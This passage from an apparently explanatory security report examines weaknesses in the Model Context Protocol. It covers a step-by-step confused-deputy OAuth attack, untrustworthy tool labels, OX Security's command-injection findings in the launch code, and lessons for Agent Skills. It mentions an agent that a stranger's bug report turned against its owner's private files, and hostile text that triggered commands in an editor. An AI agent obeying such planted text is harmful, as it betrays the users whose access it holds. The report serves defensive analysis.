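Under the current rules, the client's request in step 4 contains the hostile server's address. The login service can refuse an address it doesn't know or issue a token marked for that address. The company's document server must reject such a token because it is marked for a different server.

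Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to give the address of the server they want a token for, and requires servers to check that the token was issued for them. This check relies on the login service to mark the token as meant for that server, which the service may not support. Clients must send the address anyway, and a login service that ignores it will issue an unmarked token. A server that follows the rules must then confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject it.

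A thief who steals a token marked for one server can still use it at that server until it expires, so the specification recommends short lifetimes.

When an MCP server needs data from another company's service, it must obtain a separate token for that service and may not pass on the one it received from the client. According to MCP's guidance, passing tokens on could make the other company's logs show the wrong caller and keep its limits on each caller's requests from working. It could also let someone with a stolen token extract data through the MCP server.

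### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. An MCP server that connects agents to another company's service, such as online file storage, can make this mistake. The storage company may know the server by one fixed ID, whichever agent is using it. The same guidance explains how an attacker can exploit that:

1. The user connects an agent and approves the MCP server's access to the storage account. The storage company saves a cookie in the user's browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
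2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the MCP server and gives a reply address that he controls.
3. He sends the user a link that starts a login for his client.
4. The user clicks the link. The storage company recognises the cookie and the MCP server's ID, and skips its permission page.
5. The MCP server sends the login code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and uses the storage account through the server.

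The user approved one agent, but the cookie recorded approval of the whole MCP server. To prevent the attack, the server must show its own consent page before it contacts the storage company. The page must show the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the reply, and the server must store the user's approvals separately for each client.

The July 2026 version discourages the kind of automatic registration used in step 2, but the replacement method also lets an unknown client identify itself, through a description on a web page. A server that accepts any client would still need the consent page.

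An agent can be a confused deputy too. In the GitHub demonstration described earlier, the agent used the owner's access to private files on behalf of a stranger who had posted a bug report. The login rules can't detect this, because the user, the server and the token are all genuine.

### Labels that clients can't rely on

Since March 2025, a server has been able to label a tool with four hints: whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If the hints are missing, a client should assume by default that the tool can change and destroy things, that repeating a call may do harm, and that the tool interacts with the outside world. In a post on these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) concedes that many servers omit them and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

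When the maintainers first discussed adding labels that describe what a tool does, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it can't trust. A hostile server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. As a compromise, the maintainers kept the labels but required clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

This moves the problem to deciding which servers to trust. According to the post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. On such a client, a user who installs a hostile server also accepts its labels, so the rule gives the least protection against hostile servers.

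The labels are more useful between parties that already trust each other. A company that runs its own servers could use them to stop an agent that has read private data from calling tools that contact outside systems. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed further labels for trust and sensitivity to make such rules easier to write.

The post also distinguishes a hint from a contract. It argues that if safety depends on a statement being true, the statement doesn't belong in a label, and something else, such as a sandbox or the permission system, has to enforce it. Whether safety depends on its being true is a good test for any field in a tool standard.

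### The dispute over local launch

In April 2026, the company OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which claims that MCP's official developer kits have a critical flaw. To start a local server, an application passes a command from its settings to the kit, and the kit runs the command without checking that it starts an MCP server.

This adds little danger when the user writes the settings on their own computer. But some web applications let visitors add a server through a form. A visitor can then enter any command, and the application runs it on the company's machine. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms this way or by related methods.

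OX's best argument is that developers of many products made the same mistake. A safer kit would protect every product that updated to it, while separate repairs leave some products exposed. Only three of the ten affected products in OX's table had a fix. OX asked Anthropic to limit the kits to a list of permitted commands or to let them start only servers declared in a manifest.

According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers are responsible for sanitizing the input. The strongest argument for this view is that local launch exists to start programs. The application, unlike the kit, can check whether a command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger.

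A list of permitted commands might also achieve little, because many servers start through general-purpose programs such as `npx`, which can download and run other packages. OX's own table includes Upsonic, a product whose list of permitted commands an attacker could bypass using `npx` and `npm` options. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* wrote that an attacker who supplies both the command and the server can put the malicious code in the server.

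Anthropic is mostly right that the mistake is the application's, because an application that runs a stranger's command is flawed whichever library it uses. But OX is right that the kits could make this mistake harder to make. An application that uses only remote servers doesn't need to launch local ones, so a kit could keep local launch off until the developer turns it on. This would probably have stopped the attack on DocsGPT, one of the ten products, in which someone who intercepted the connection could change its type. It wouldn't help code editors, which need local servers.

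OX's findings have more than one cause, although OX traces them all to one. In the editor Windsurf, hostile text could trigger a command without any click from the user, so the editor's approval step also failed. OX also got a test payload into 9 of 11 registries, a vetting failure that a change to the kits wouldn't have prevented.

OX's own estimates of exposure are more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Automated builds inflate download counts, and a reachable server is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command. OX also has a commercial interest, since its products now detect the problem.

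The July 2026 version didn't adopt OX's proposals, and its list of changes includes no limit on launch commands. Instead, the security guidance requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. This protects someone installing a server on their own laptop, but not a public web application, where the visitor who enters the command could also approve it.

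### The official registry and the move to a foundation

MCP's official registry opened as a preview in September 2025. It stores descriptions of servers and points to packages hosted elsewhere. A publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name, and the package must contain a matching name. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to catalogues that reuse its listings.

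A verified name is therefore good evidence of who published a server but not of what the server does. The developer of postmark-mcp could have passed this check under his own GitHub name, though a user who expected Postmark's domain in the name might have noticed that it was missing.

The protocol itself doesn't supply this evidence. In its scope statement, one of the Model Context Protocol's interest groups assigns server identity, origin and signs of trust to the registry and a related effort called Server Card. A user who copies a server's address from a web page and connects directly bypasses the registry's check.

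In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP's maintainers had prepared for shared control by adopting a formal governance structure and setting maintenance commitments for the developer kits, both listed in the protocol's November 2025 change log.

The donation ended Anthropic's sole ownership of the standard but didn't settle who repairs shared code. Four months later, OX was still asking Anthropic for a fix, and Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic remained responsible for the kits.

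### What carries over to Agent Skills

Anthropic released Agent Skills as an open standard in the same month, after MCP had gone through three revisions. Some of MCP's lessons don't apply to skills, because a skill is a folder of files and not a connection, but the standard mostly leaves out the lessons that do apply.

| Lesson | MCP in July 2026 | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A remote server has a web address, and the registry checks names | Lacking |
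| Authorization | Tokens for a single server, where a remote server uses them | The login procedure doesn't carry over, but limits on credentials do |
| Integrity of definitions | Optional notices of changes | Lacking, though easier to add |
| Declared permissions | Labels that clients must distrust by default | Partly adopted, as an experimental field |
| Safe defaults | Consent before one-click installation, with a sandbox recommended | Lacking for scripts, although copying a skill runs nothing |
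| Repair of shared flaws | Maintainers revise the standard and the kits | Each product handles it separately |

**Identity.** A remote server's address links it to whoever controls the domain, but a copied skill folder has no such link, so the attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills could start with files identical to the real ones. The standard would need a signature that a host can check wherever the folder came from. A field for the publisher's name wouldn't help, because any author could write "Paperclip" in it.

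**Authorization.** A skill is a folder, which an agent doesn't log in to, so most of the OAuth procedure doesn't apply to skills. A skill's script resembles a local MCP server, which is supposed to take its credentials from the computer's environment instead of using OAuth. MCP therefore has no good solution to copy for the case closest to a skill. Skills could still adopt the idea of issuing a credential for one purpose. A skill could name the credentials it needs, and the host could give its scripts only those. The host would also have to run the scripts in a sandbox to stop them from searching the disk for other credentials.

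**Integrity of definitions.** An MCP server may change its tools at any time. It should notify clients that have asked for notices, but a hostile server can simply not send them, and the specification doesn't require a client to ask the user for approval again. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists missing integrity and verification controls as a threat category separate from weak authentication.

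Skills have an advantage here because their files stay the same until someone edits or updates them. The standard could require hosts to record a hash of the folder when the user approves a skill, and to ask for approval again if the hash changes. This would take little work and catch any change to the folder, though not to the web pages it links to.

**Declared permissions.** The `allowed-tools` field in a skill asks the host to run the listed tools without prompting the user, but doesn't limit the skill to those tools. MCP has a similar label that marks a tool as read-only, which a client may use to skip its confirmation prompt. MCP clients must distrust that label when it comes from an unknown server, but the Agent Skills specification has no such rule for `allowed-tools`. If a product applies the field without further checks, a stranger's file can turn off prompts that would have protected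 the user. The specification should require hosts to treat the list as a request that the user can refuse.

**Safe defaults.** Installing a skill is safer than connecting a local server, because copying a folder doesn't run any code, while connecting the server starts a program immediately. That advantage ends when the agent runs one of the skill's scripts, and the skills standard has no rule about sandboxing or approval for scripts. MCP is only slightly stricter, since it recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one. A binding rule denying scripts network access without the user's permission would break some useful skills until users granted it, but it would also stop a carelessly built host from exposing everything by default.

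**Repair of shared flaws.** MCP's maintainers can respond to a known flaw with a rule for every client. Their guidance now forbids clients from opening login addresses through a command shell, which was the error in mcp-remote. Agent Skills defines a file format and leaves each product to decide how to load and run the files, so neither a bug in one product's loader nor its fix automatically spreads to the others. Fixing a weakness in the format itself, such as the missing signature, would require changes to several dozen products.

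MCP also makes that kind of change easier to manage. Since July 2026, every request has included the client's protocol version, and a server can reject a version it doesn't support. A SKILL.md file has no field for the version of the standard. If a later version made `allowed-tools` a real limit, a host couldn't tell whether an author had written the list as a limit or only to avoid prompts.

The difference between files and connections may also shrink, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) now lists an extension called "Skills over MCP" that lets agents discover and use skills through a server. MCP's login rules could then control who receives a skill, but the server's operator could change a skill's instructions between sessions. Recording a hash at approval would therefore matter more for those skills than for a folder on the user's disk.
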